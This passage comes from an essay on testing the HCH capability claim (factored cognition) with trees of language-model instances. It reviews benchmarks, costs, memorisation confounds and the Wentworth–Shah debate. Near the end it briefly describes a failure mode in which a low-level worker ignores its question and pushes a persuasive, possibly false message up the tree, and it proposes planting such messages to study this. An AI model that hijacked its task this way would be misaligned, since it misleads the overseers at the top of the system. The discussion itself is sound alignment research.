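Deeper trees sometimes scored worse. With Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, the score on the code repository fell from 66% without sub-calls to 44% with three levels, and the score on OOLONG fell from 48% with one level to 32% with three. Qwen3-Coder often wrote code with syntax errors, and every sub-call that wrote its own code could fail in the same way.

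Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of sub-problems that depend on one another. Recursion raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but the average conceals large losses:

| Subject | GPT-5.2 in one call | With recursion | With recursion and hints on dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
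| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Code, which is good at following exact rules, may account for much of the gain in logic and chess. The mathematics and computer science scores are more relevant to HCH. The same model did much worse than a single call when it had to choose the decomposition, and somewhat better than one when the researchers told it how to divide the problems. The hints may also have helped in other ways, for example by making the model use sub-calls where it would otherwise have tried to write a program. Even so, the workers could clearly solve the sub-problems, and the difficulty lay in organising the work.

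### When short pieces beat a long text

A divided reading of a long text can go wrong in three places. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, express the share of the ideal score that survives as a product:

ρ = ρ<sub>task</sub> × ρ<sub>agg</sub> × ρ<sub>model</sub>

ρ<sub>task</sub> is the fraction of the ideal score that remains if every worker writes the best possible report on its own piece and an ideal manager combines the reports. ρ<sub>agg</sub> is the fraction of that score left when the actual manager replaces the ideal one, and ρ<sub>model</sub> is the fraction left after the workers' mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the divided system keeps 73% of the ideal score and beats a single call only if that call keeps less.

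Better workers can raise ρ<sub>model</sub> but not ρ<sub>task</sub>, which is low if the answer depends on connections that no short report can preserve.

Longer texts favour division if a single call gets worse fast enough as length increases. Xu and colleagues measure loss as −log ρ, which turns the product into a sum. With pieces of fixed size and a bounded loss per piece, the total loss grows at most in proportion to the length T. If that total is bT and a single call's loss grows faster, say as aT<sup>2</sup>, division has the lower loss for every text longer than b/a. The argument is sound, but a single call's loss does not grow this fast on every task. For example, GPT-4o still looked up a value in a list correctly every time at 128,000 tokens.

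Other models declined sharply. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on inputs of 128,000 tokens:

| Task | One call | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | Best piece size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.15 | 0.99 | 1.00 (16,000 or 32,000) |
| Find the *k*-th largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.57 (16,000) |
| Open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.63 (16,000) |
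| Multiple-choice questions about a text | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 (4,000) |
| Summarise a text | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.28 (8,000) |
| Name a hidden character in a script | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 (64,000) |

(The open questions are scored by F1, the summaries by word overlap and the rest by accuracy.)

On the first five tasks, division at the best piece size beat the single call. Choosing the best of seven sizes after seeing the results slightly overstates the advantage of division, but in a separate test on open questions and summaries, ten sample documents were enough to find the same best size for this model. Extra computation is also unlikely to explain the result. Both versions read the text once, and the divided version adds only instructions, reports and the manager's work. Division can even reduce computation, because attention compares each token with others in the same context, so eight pieces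 of 16,000 tokens need about an eighth as many comparisons as one text of 128,000.

The column for 1,000-token pieces matters most for HCH, since a person can read only about 1,300 tokens in four minutes. With pieces that small, division still helped with the list of values and the numbers, but it did worse than the single call on all four tasks that involve understanding a text. The same model gained from division into larger pieces, so either the workers saw too little or the manager had too much to combine. About 128 reports of 100 tokens each come to nearly 13,000 tokens, ten times a ten-minute worker's reading allowance. A tree could combine the reports in stages, but GPT-3 lost information when it summarized books that way.

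A good decomposition may require giving workers a different question from the original, as in the task of finding the *k*-th smallest number in a long list. If the task is to find the second-smallest number and each worker returns only the second-smallest in its piece, the answer may be lost, because it could be the smallest number in its piece. Each worker has to return its two smallest numbers. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planning model rewrites the instructions in this way, and its prompts did better than a simple manual version that gave every worker the original question.

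No such trick worked for identifying the hidden character. A reader has to follow how the other characters address and refer to that person throughout the script. A worker with 1,000 tokens can't tell which remarks will matter, so it would have to report nearly all of them.

### One agent compared with a group

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held the allowance for thinking tokens equal and compared one agent with five kinds of group. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required several facts, where one fact is often needed to find the next. In one design, workers solve roughly independent sub-tasks in parallel. In another, they take ordered steps and pass on their results, as in a relay. A third design has several workers attempt the whole question and a judge choose among their answers. Averaged over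 four models and both sets, accuracy was as follows:

| Thinking tokens allowed in total | One agent | Ordered steps | Parallel sub-tasks | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

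At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average of the four, and it typically used fewer tokens than the groups. The groups' lead at 100 tokens is doubtful because most of it comes from two Gemini models, and Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's software does not control thinking budgets reliably.

The last two columns compare division with repeated attempts at the same budget. Parallel sub-tasks did better up to 2,000 tokens and worse from 5,000. This makes sense if a very small share of the budget is enough for part of a question but not for the whole. It slightly favours HCH, where each worker has little time. However, the differences are only a few percentage points, and one undivided agent outperformed both methods from 500 tokens up.

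Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a group's final worker receives, which the other workers produce from C. By a standard result called the data processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a text cannot add information about the answer, so an ideal reader of the whole text does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages.

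The theorem does not account for how hard it is to extract the answer, which is the difficulty HCH is meant to address. The statement of a mathematical problem determines the answer, but finding it can take months. A message containing a lemma adds no information in this sense, but it may save most of the work of finding the answer.

Real models also read imperfectly, and dividing the work can help when the text is badly corrupted. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the ordered steps did clearly better than the single agent, and masking 70% of the tokens had a similar effect. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

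The groups also lost correct answers that their workers had found. In one analysis, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 questions correctly as a single agent but not as a group working in ordered steps. In 23 of these, the right answer appeared in the group's reasoning but not in its final reply. The single agent also found the right answer but dropped it in nine of the 72 questions that only the group got right.

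Yang and Shi tested a different kind of group in a simulated customer service department. One agent planned and talked to the customer, another looked up and changed records, and a third advised on company policy. The group could write about four times as many tokens as a typical single-agent run. It still did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and department that passed the researchers' basic checks, and tied in the other. Across the main comparisons, the group succeeded 28 percentage points less often. With no token limit, it at best matched the single agent, while writing 5.5 times as many tokens.

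The planner in this group never saw the exact specifications of the second agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi intended to fix this fault and repeat the tests but did not, so their result may reflect one badly informed planner more than groups in general. It also shows how easily an isolated worker can lack essential information. Unlike HCH, the group divided the work by role, which did not give any worker a smaller problem to solve.

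Yang and Shi tested a rule from Yubin Kim and colleagues, who had compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and group designs. Under the rule, a group helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts when it succeeds more often. In customer service, the group scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. Yang and Shi also cite Jwalapuram and colleagues, who found that automatically designed groups mostly did worse than a vote among five attempts, while costing up to ten times as much.

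### Which tasks divide well

The most important factor seems to be whether a short report can contain everything the next worker needs. To find the second-smallest number, for example, a worker needs to report only two numbers from its list, however long the list is. In OOLONG-Pairs, workers can reduce each entry to a label separately, and a program can then compare the labels. The task involves every pair of entries, but labelling is its only difficult step.

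Dividing a problem can work even when its parts depend on one another. The sub-problems in LongCoT-mini depend on earlier results, but those results are short, and recursion worked once the model had hints about how to divide the problem. Dependence does more harm when nobody knows in advance which details will matter, as with the hidden character.

Mistakes in the parts do less harm when they are easy to detect. If tests can show that a piece of code is wrong, another worker can repair it before anyone builds on it. The multi-hop questions had no such check, so a wrong fact early in a relay could mislead all the later workers.

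### What these systems would need to test the claim

The capability claim doesn't require divided work to be cheaper than continuous work. A tree of ten-minute workers that used ten times as many tokens as one long call could still support the claim, provided the total was affordable. A system whose workers think for hours could beat one long call at equal cost without supporting the claim.

A programming workflow illustrates the second case. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. The main agent turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests, planned the program, and gave the features to fresh subagents one at a time. When the researchers fed the programs random input, the new versions were typically at least as reliable as the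 human-written ones.

Each subagent began with a clean context containing only its own task, much like a worker in HCH. But the main agent had an extra-high thinking budget and a million-token window, which holds text that would take a person 52 hours to read. Reducing the thinking budget made the results noticeably worse, especially in complex coding and debugging. A person also decided what to do where the manual was unclear. Shafique and colleagues compared the programs with human-written code, not with a single agent's work, so the results don't show how much the subagents contributed.

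A test of the capability claim would have to put the main agent under the same limits as every other agent. No worker could then hold the whole plan, and coordinators would have to pass parts of it to one another by pointer. The limits would also have to cover any code a subagent reads from its predecessors.

Recursive Language Models already usefully restrict what the coordinator sees. It sees the text's length and opening words and only a short part of what its code prints, so it effectively has just a pointer to the rest. But it can work for many rounds and send a sub-call far more text than a person could read in ten minutes. An experimenter would have to cap the total amount each call reads and thinks, and use the same model for every call.

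Hermes comes closest to the limits of a short-lived worker. A subagent can write up to 7,680 tokens per task, or about 38 minutes of verbal thought at the rate assumed earlier, and the coordinator can write about 1,000 per step. Cutting the subagents' limit to 1,200 tokens would bring them near the ten-minute worker. The software would also have to stop the coordinator from passing on the whole problem and let subagents delegate further. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* already limits the number of iterations in its recursion, and that limit could serve as a call budget.

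The problems would also have to be harder for the worker. Qwen3-4B solved more than a third of the competition problems in one 8,000-token call, so a tree could not improve the result on many of them. A better test would use problems that a capped instance almost never solves, even in as many separate attempts as the tree has calls. If the tree solved them, the extra attempts could not explain its success, and comparing it with one long call could then show how much the short turns had reduced performance.

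## Do model instances test the claim better than human workers?

In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought's staff recalled that choosing a task for their trials with people had felt about as hard as choosing the mechanism for dividing it. They had considered essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. When a trial failed, they could not tell whether a simpler task would have made a better test or whether the mechanism did not work. Replacing the people with models might remove some causes of failure unrelated to dividing the work, such as unpractised volunteers.

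The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Instances fit the structure of HCH, because an experimenter can copy, reset and resume them exactly.
2. Large trees become affordable.
3. The limits bind, so that a capped instance really has to manage without long thought.
4. The instances divide the task themselves.
5. The results transfer to the trees that the capability claim is about.

Model instances are clearly better than human workers on structure and cost. Experiments differ in whether the limits constrain the work, who divides the task and how far the results transfer, and most of those described so far fall short on at least one of these points.

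### Pausing and copying a worker

When Hugh asks a question in HCH, the answer comes back at once, and he carries on with everything he had in mind. Real people have to wait. Suppose a worker must decide whether a clinical trial was blinded, asks whether the participants knew which group they were in, and gets the answer the next day. Ought's three ways of handling this each sacrifice something different:

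| What the organisers do | What happens in the example | What they sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the clock | The same worker reads the answer the next day and continues | The time limit, since the worker has had a night to think |
| Hand over the workspace | Another worker continues from the answer and the notes | Whatever the first worker knew but did not write down |
| Ask for a program in advance | Before leaving, the worker specifies how to turn the answers into a verdict | The chance to react to an answer, for example by asking how the participants found out |

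Ought preferred the handover and thought the loss of memory was probably acceptable if workers could add notes. But the loss makes the test stricter than HCH, where Hugh keeps his train of thought. If a tree of people with handovers fails, the missing memories may be the cause.

An experimenter can measure that loss with model instances. In one run, each waiting instance resumes with everything it has read and written, including its reasoning. In another, a fresh instance gets only the notes. The difference between the two scores shows how much the handover lowers performance. No experiment with people can isolate this effect, because a person who has read the answer and carried on cannot then forget it.

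Some versions of HCH also let a worker ask an assistant follow-up questions. In Ought's example, a worker asks for the size of an American football field and then asks the same assistant about a soccer field. The worker can also return to the assistant as it was before the second question and ask something else. Functional data structures in programming work this way, because each change creates a new version and leaves the old one intact. Ought remarks that "Humans are not functional data structures", so its trials would have needed a different person for each follow-up.

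Instances are not perfect functional data structures either. Restoring an instance's text does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as editing a file or sending a message to a user. Some commercial services also hide a model's reasoning, which may prevent an experimenter from restoring the instance. To control actions on the outside world, Ought proposed a pointer that workers cannot copy. A worker who passes the pointer on loses access to it, and sending a message through it uses it up and returns a new one, so two workers can never act on the same file at once. An experimenter can also save the complete state of a virtual computer along with the text. These precautions take some work, but there are no comparable ones for people.

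### What a large tree costs

A tree with two levels of delegation and 100 assistants per worker has 10,101 workers (1 + 100 + 10,000). At 15 minutes each, they need about 2,525 hours.

In October 2019, more than 60 participants together spent over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. At that rate, this tree would have taken 17 weeks to answer one question. A test on 50 questions would have taken 63 years of full-time work. Participants were also hard to find. Earlier that year, Christiano's *Ought*, an appeal for support that disclosed he was a donor and board member, had asked readers to sign up for the experiments.

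Handovers increase the number of people needed. If each of the 101 workers who delegate asks all 100 questions at once, a second person has to take over each of those workspaces when the answers arrive, and the total rises only to 10,202 people. If they ask one question at a time, so that each answer can inform the next question, each of those workspaces passes through 101 people and the total rises to 20,201. Each new person also has to read the notes before continuing the work.

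Suppose each model call reads 2,000 tokens and writes 2,000, roughly a quarter of an hour's work at the rates assumed earlier for people. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a call costs six cents and the whole tree costs $606. People paid $20 an hour would cost about $50,500. For 50 questions, the totals are about $30,000 and $2.5 million. These prices are assumptions, but models would still cost less than people if model prices were ten times higher. The calls at the bottom can also run at the same time, so the experiment doesn't have to take weeks, and the run of a million steps without an error has shown that researchers can manage millions of calls.

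An affordable tree may still be too small for the problems that make HCH interesting. Christiano guessed that a tree of 1,111,111,111 workers could get from no calculus to general relativity. At six cents a call, that tree would cost $67 million, and he had allowed each worker a day instead of 15 minutes. Researchers can therefore afford to test trees of thousands or perhaps millions of workers. To learn about larger trees, they have to extrapolate by checking whether the results keep improving as the tree grows.

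### Whether the limits bind

A cap on reading and thinking does very little to limit an instance that already learned the subject in training. Shlegeris's sample problem for relay programming, about cubes whose digits form other cubes, comes from Project Euler, and people have published solutions on the web for years. An instance may write a working program in one short call, in which case a relay of instances would solve the problem without dividing the work.

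Experimenters can detect a remembered answer fairly easily by giving the problem to a single capped instance, but a remembered method is harder to detect. Models train on proofs, textbooks and research papers, which record the results of years of human thought. A model may have learned from them which lemma to try and which approaches usually fail. A tree of such instances might succeed only because people had already done the long thinking and written it down.

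A defender can point out that Hugh is educated too, since HCH does not require an ignorant worker. One defender imagines replacing Hugh with a team of hand-picked researchers who have good tools and plenty of data. This reply is fair for general education, because a physicist in HCH may know calculus and still face a problem that nobody has solved. But a model has studied almost every field, whereas one person knows only a few well, so the model is likely to know something close to the solution of nearly any existing problem.

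The same difficulty affects attempts to use models as subjects in psychology. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes four classic experiments with simulated participants. Recent models reproduced the findings on dividing money in the Ultimatum Game, on misleading "garden path" sentences and on obedience in Milgram's shock experiment. The fourth experiment, on the wisdom of crowds, revealed a distortion. It depends on participants who do not know the answer and err in different directions, but it is hard to find a number in an encyclopedia that was not in a large model's training data.

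Experimenters have three ways to reduce the problem.

Researchers can use new tasks, published after the model's training ended. The answers then can't be in the training data, but the methods may be, since a new competition problem can often be solved with a standard trick. New tasks also go out of date quickly, because the next model may train on them.

Invented facts last longer. The random tables that Christiano and colleagues used were a simple case, because nothing in the model's weights could reveal where an element went. A richer test could adapt an ambitious goal of the human trials, which was for people with little time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. A model has probably read every well-known textbook, but an experimenter could write one about something that does not exist, such as the grammar of a made-up language or the tax law of a made-up country.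 If the book has 150,000 words and each worker can read 1,000, it would take at least 150 workers to read it once. No worker could know the rules in advance, though all would know what grammars and tax laws are usually like. Together, the workers would have to learn the subject, which Ought's newcomer to physics could not do in 15 minutes. They would not have to discover anything, however, because the book contains the rules.

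The remaining option is a weaker model, which has less knowledge to fall back on. But models acquire knowledge and reasoning ability largely from the same training, so a model with less knowledge usually reasons worse too. In its 2022 session, Ought called the models of the time "barely capable enough to be acceptable stand-ins for crowd workers" and said that this limited what it could learn from them. Small models trained specially in reasoning are a better compromise. Qwen3-4B, the worker in Hermes, has far less knowledge than the largest models but is still fairly good at competition mathematics.

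Invented material seems the most useful of these because it removes particular knowledge without reducing the worker's intelligence. It doesn't remove habits of thought, but a person brings those to a ten-minute turn too, and the capability claim doesn't require workers to lack them.

### Who divides the task

In the 2022 session, someone asked Ought for a typical task that it would give to one of its models. The staff chose the question of whether a study was double-blind, and divided it like this:

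- Whether the study kept participants from learning their group
  - Whether it used a placebo
    - Which parts of the paper discuss one
      - Whether a given paragraph reports one
  - Whether participants could tell that they were getting the placebo
- Whether the study also kept the researchers from knowing

By the fourth level, the model has one paragraph and an easy question, and it can reply with the relevant phrases and a confidence level. But anyone who can draw up this list of questions already understands what blinding is, how a placebo contributes to it and where a paper is likely to mention one. If the tree answers correctly, the models have shown only that they can read paragraphs.

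John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of HCH, has complained that this kind of result misleads newcomers. A popular AI safety course covered the subject with two papers that, by his description, picked easily divided tasks and fixed the decomposition in advance. As far as he knew, the course did not mention the Relay Game.

Researchers have also tried having models write the decompositions. By October 2019, Ought was exploring whether language models could do this, and reported 30% accuracy on a set of complex questions about facts on the web. More recent systems have done much better on some tasks, but on the mathematics problems in LongCoT-mini, GPT-5.2 did far worse with its own decompositions than with the researchers' hints.

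However, experimenters have to give workers some instructions, and it is unclear how much help is too much. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, regards shared instructions as one of the main advantages of models. In a human organisation, teaching everyone an elaborate way of working together takes more effort as the number of people grows. In a tree where every worker is the same model, developers need to establish it only once, so they can use a much more sophisticated one. Wentworth accepted this point, but added that if the success of HCH depended on it, its defenders should make it more central to their proposals and prioritise testing it on people now.

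An instruction to state one's assumptions, or to list several approaches before choosing one, applies to any task and leaves the decomposition to the worker. An instruction to find the paragraphs about placebos is specific to one task and does part of the decomposition for the worker. Writing the instructions before choosing the tasks is a simple safeguard, because the writer then cannot include part of the solution.

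Training a model to delegate gives it the practice that human volunteers lacked, and iterated amplification would involve such training anyway. But the model might learn to divide only one kind of problem. After its training, Hermes did better than a single long call on mathematics but not on science questions. As a similar precaution, an experimenter has to test the model on tasks unlike those in its training to find out whether it has learned to divide tasks in general.

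### From models to HCH

A tree of model instances is not HCH, because HCH consists of one person's answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models do not react as people do when a small change in wording alters a question's meaning. Different models also responded quite differently from one another. Rewording matters a lot in a tree because every sub-question restates part of the question above it. A person might notice that one word has changed the task, while a model might answer the more familiar question. On other sub-questions, the model might read more carefully. A tree of models could therefore do better or worse than a tree of people, and its score alone is not enough to tell which.

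Taken literally, the capability claim is about what a person can do in ten minutes, so testing models instead leaves a real gap. The usual reply is that nobody plans to build a tree of people. Iterated amplification would use models as workers, so a test on models is closer to that plan than a test on volunteers. Ought's trials had the opposite gap, since they tested people to learn about methods meant for AI. Evans described them as experiments with human participants and no machine learning, meant to learn whether amplification and debate were viable ways to align AI. Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, argued in a talk that researchers could make progress on machine learning for open-ended questions, such as whether to have a medical procedure, by studying how people approach them. Now that capable models exist, researchers can test the models directly.

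Shah also pictures the worker as an AI system with roughly human competence that simply tries to do its task and has none of a person's other wants, rather than as a faithful copy of a person. He thinks producing such a system may be the hard part of the plan. If he is right about what amplification needs, a model's failure to behave like a human subject is no objection to using it.

However, today's instances may not resemble the workers that amplification would eventually use. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that the workers near the top of the imagined tree come from later rounds of training, so one should think of them as far more capable than the initial model. On this view, it does not matter if a tree of early models fails at an important problem, as long as the next round does better.

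Someone could use this argument to excuse almost any failure, since there is always a later round. But each round trains a new model to imitate a group's joint answers, which can improve the model only if the group outperforms a single member, and researchers can test whether it does. Similarly, Shah agrees that the exponential size of the tree is a reason for optimism only if a small group of 15-minute workers at least slightly outperforms one such worker, a medium-sized group outperforms a small one, and so on. An experiment with current models can check the first few of these comparisons without having to solve any important problem.

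### What each result would show

Success and failure mean different things for different workers:

| Worker | If the tree succeeds | If the tree fails |
|---|---|---|
| People with ten minutes | Strong evidence for the claim, unless one person solved the problem alone | Weak evidence against it, since the people may have lacked practice or suitable software |
| Weak model instances | Strong evidence that division can make up for weak workers | Almost no evidence, since they may be unable to do even the smallest pieces |
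| Strong instances without caps | Evidence that division is useful, but not that short turns are enough | Evidence that the task is hard to divide even for workers with plenty of time |
| Strong, capped instances on familiar tasks | Weak evidence, since the method may come from training | Fairly strong evidence against the claim, if the model has practised delegating |
| Strong, capped instances on invented material | Strong evidence for tasks of that kind | Some evidence against the claim, though the caps may have been too tight |

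The exception in the first row is a practical concern. A participant in the Relay Game told Wentworth that some problems ended when one player, usually the same one, ignored the shared notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Such a solution is counted as the relay's success even though dividing the work did not contribute to it.

Bayes' rule makes the comparison more precise. It multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio

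P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

Suppose that someone starts at 50% and thinks the trees would succeed at the following rates:

| Test | Chance of success if the claim is true | Chance of success if it is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |
| Capped instances, familiar tasks | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Capped instances, invented material | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

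Here "the claim" means the version with a feasible call budget. The rates are made up, but the general pattern is easy to defend. A failed human trial lowers the estimate by only five points, because such trials can fail for many reasons even if the claim is true. A strong model's success on a familiar task raises the estimate by only ten, since the model could succeed for many reasons even if the claim is false. A test that uses invented material is informative whether it succeeds or fails.

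One defender of amplification similarly thought that Ought chose tasks where success would have supported a case for safe AI, not tasks where failure would have shown that factored cognition could not work. He did not expect a few people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read without additional tricks, and he thought amplification might work even if nobody ever did.

No single experiment can establish that *any* task divides into ten-minute parts. A counterexample could refute the claim, but the experimenter would have to show that no decomposition of the task works. A failed tree shows only that its workers did not find a working decomposition.

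### Wentworth's objections and the replies

Not everyone would start at 50%. In a 2022 post that he called a rant and did not fully endorse, Wentworth renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that ordinary working life already provides overwhelming evidence against it. He wrote that anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at dividing cognitive problems.

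Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve but knows little law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expects them to produce a worse contract than a business owner who is also a legal expert. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could not program and the engineers who worked for them. People have had centuries and strong financial incentives to solve this problem, and still have no general solution. He thinks this is because good ways to split a problem are scarce. Production lines and competitive markets rely on good splits that somebody has already found, and finding new ones is hard.

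Another commenter gave an example from designing equipment with lasers. Ten people can build something that none of them could build alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly and end up with largely overlapping knowledge. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and only someone who understands both will think of it. He expected the project to collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time, which is close to a direct denial of the capability claim.

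These examples support the claim's critics, but they mostly concern efficiency and quality in organisations that also have limited staff. Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH, asked why the same problems should persist if all workers share the same goals and labour is free. He argued that, in economic theory, most waste in organisations comes from people having different interests, which copies of Hugh do not.

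Wentworth replied that much of the difficulty lies in passing on information, and that shared goals do not remove this difficulty. Another participant gave an example from his shared house during the Covid pandemic. The residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They then agreed that each person would estimate the risk of an activity and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations largely stopped, because everyone could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others. Like the residents before they set a price, a worker low in a tree does not know how much an answer matters to the worker at the top. Ought's call budgets may help a little, since a sub-question that comes with 1,000 calls is presumably worth more effort than one that comes with three.

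The capability claim could be true even if the tree were very inefficient. One commenter proposed what he called a crackpot model, based on a few programming projects, in which a team's output grows with the square root of its size. For 10,101 workers, a number far outside his experience, the model gives about 100 times the output of one worker. The tree's 2,525 hours would then be worth about 25 hours of one person's work, a loss of 99%. Even so, people who never think for more than 15 minutes could together do what takes one person several days. The claim would be doubtful if output stopped growing at some team size.

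Wentworth thinks it does stop, at least for some problems. In an earlier discussion of his research plans, a defender of HCH had suggested that the evidence from bureaucracies shows only that it would be inefficient. Wentworth answered that some kinds of thinking cannot be delegated at all. If Hugh knows too little about a field to tell an expert from a prestigious fake, he probably also knows too little to choose someone who can. Asking more copies moves the problem to another level. Likewise, if the worker at the top words the question badly, nobody below can be sure what he meant.

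The defender proposed that the top worker should pass a hard question on unchanged, instead of dividing it, to something like a scientific community inside the tree. Many teams would try different approaches, while others criticised them and others decided which work looked promising. Pointers would let any worker look up the original question and ask what a word in it meant. More than 99% of the effort could go into catching mistakes.

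Wentworth doubted that Hugh would know how to set up such a community. If it overlooked an important question that Hugh did not know either, he would have no way to notice. Wentworth complained that whenever someone finds a flaw in HCH, its defenders reply that the people inside could do something about it, so the scheme relies on a long, unwritten list of precautions. The defender agreed that the list exists and said it was why the system has a human in it. He was fairly confident that a carefully chosen team would think of the right precautions.

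He was less confident about iterated amplification, which cannot support such elaborate structures. A tree of 10,101 calls is also too small for them. If the best defence of HCH requires whole scientific communities at each difficult point, researchers cannot currently run a tree large enough to test it, whether the workers are models or people.

Some of the disagreement is easier to test with models. Wentworth worries that persuasive messages will spread through a large tree whether or not they are true. A worker far down might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with a convincing argument for why. Each worker above has to decide whether to pass this on. With enough workers, there will be many such messages, and the most persuasive ones will reach the top. A commenter suggested that regular experiments would keep the workers' beliefs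 accurate, and Wentworth agreed that he would then be much more optimistic. With model instances, a researcher could plant such a message at the bottom of a tree, measure how many levels up it is passed, and repeat the test with and without letting workers check facts.

Both sides also relied heavily on imagining copies of themselves. Before anyone had played the Relay Game, Shah predicted that the cube puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him. Using Shlegeris's estimate of five hours, that meant over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. He suspected the relay would never solve it unless one player could do so alone, and later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. Yet he felt confident that a group of Shahs would do far better than one Shah, given time to get used to a way of working together. Wentworth pictured copies of himself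 politely refusing to take part in HCH, though he thought a small team of them would do well if they could organise themselves. He also suspected that most people believe an organisation of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

Nobody can check these predictions about Shah and Wentworth, but an experimenter can copy a model, let the copies practise a way of working together, and compare groups of different sizes. This would test Shah's prediction for at least one kind of worker.
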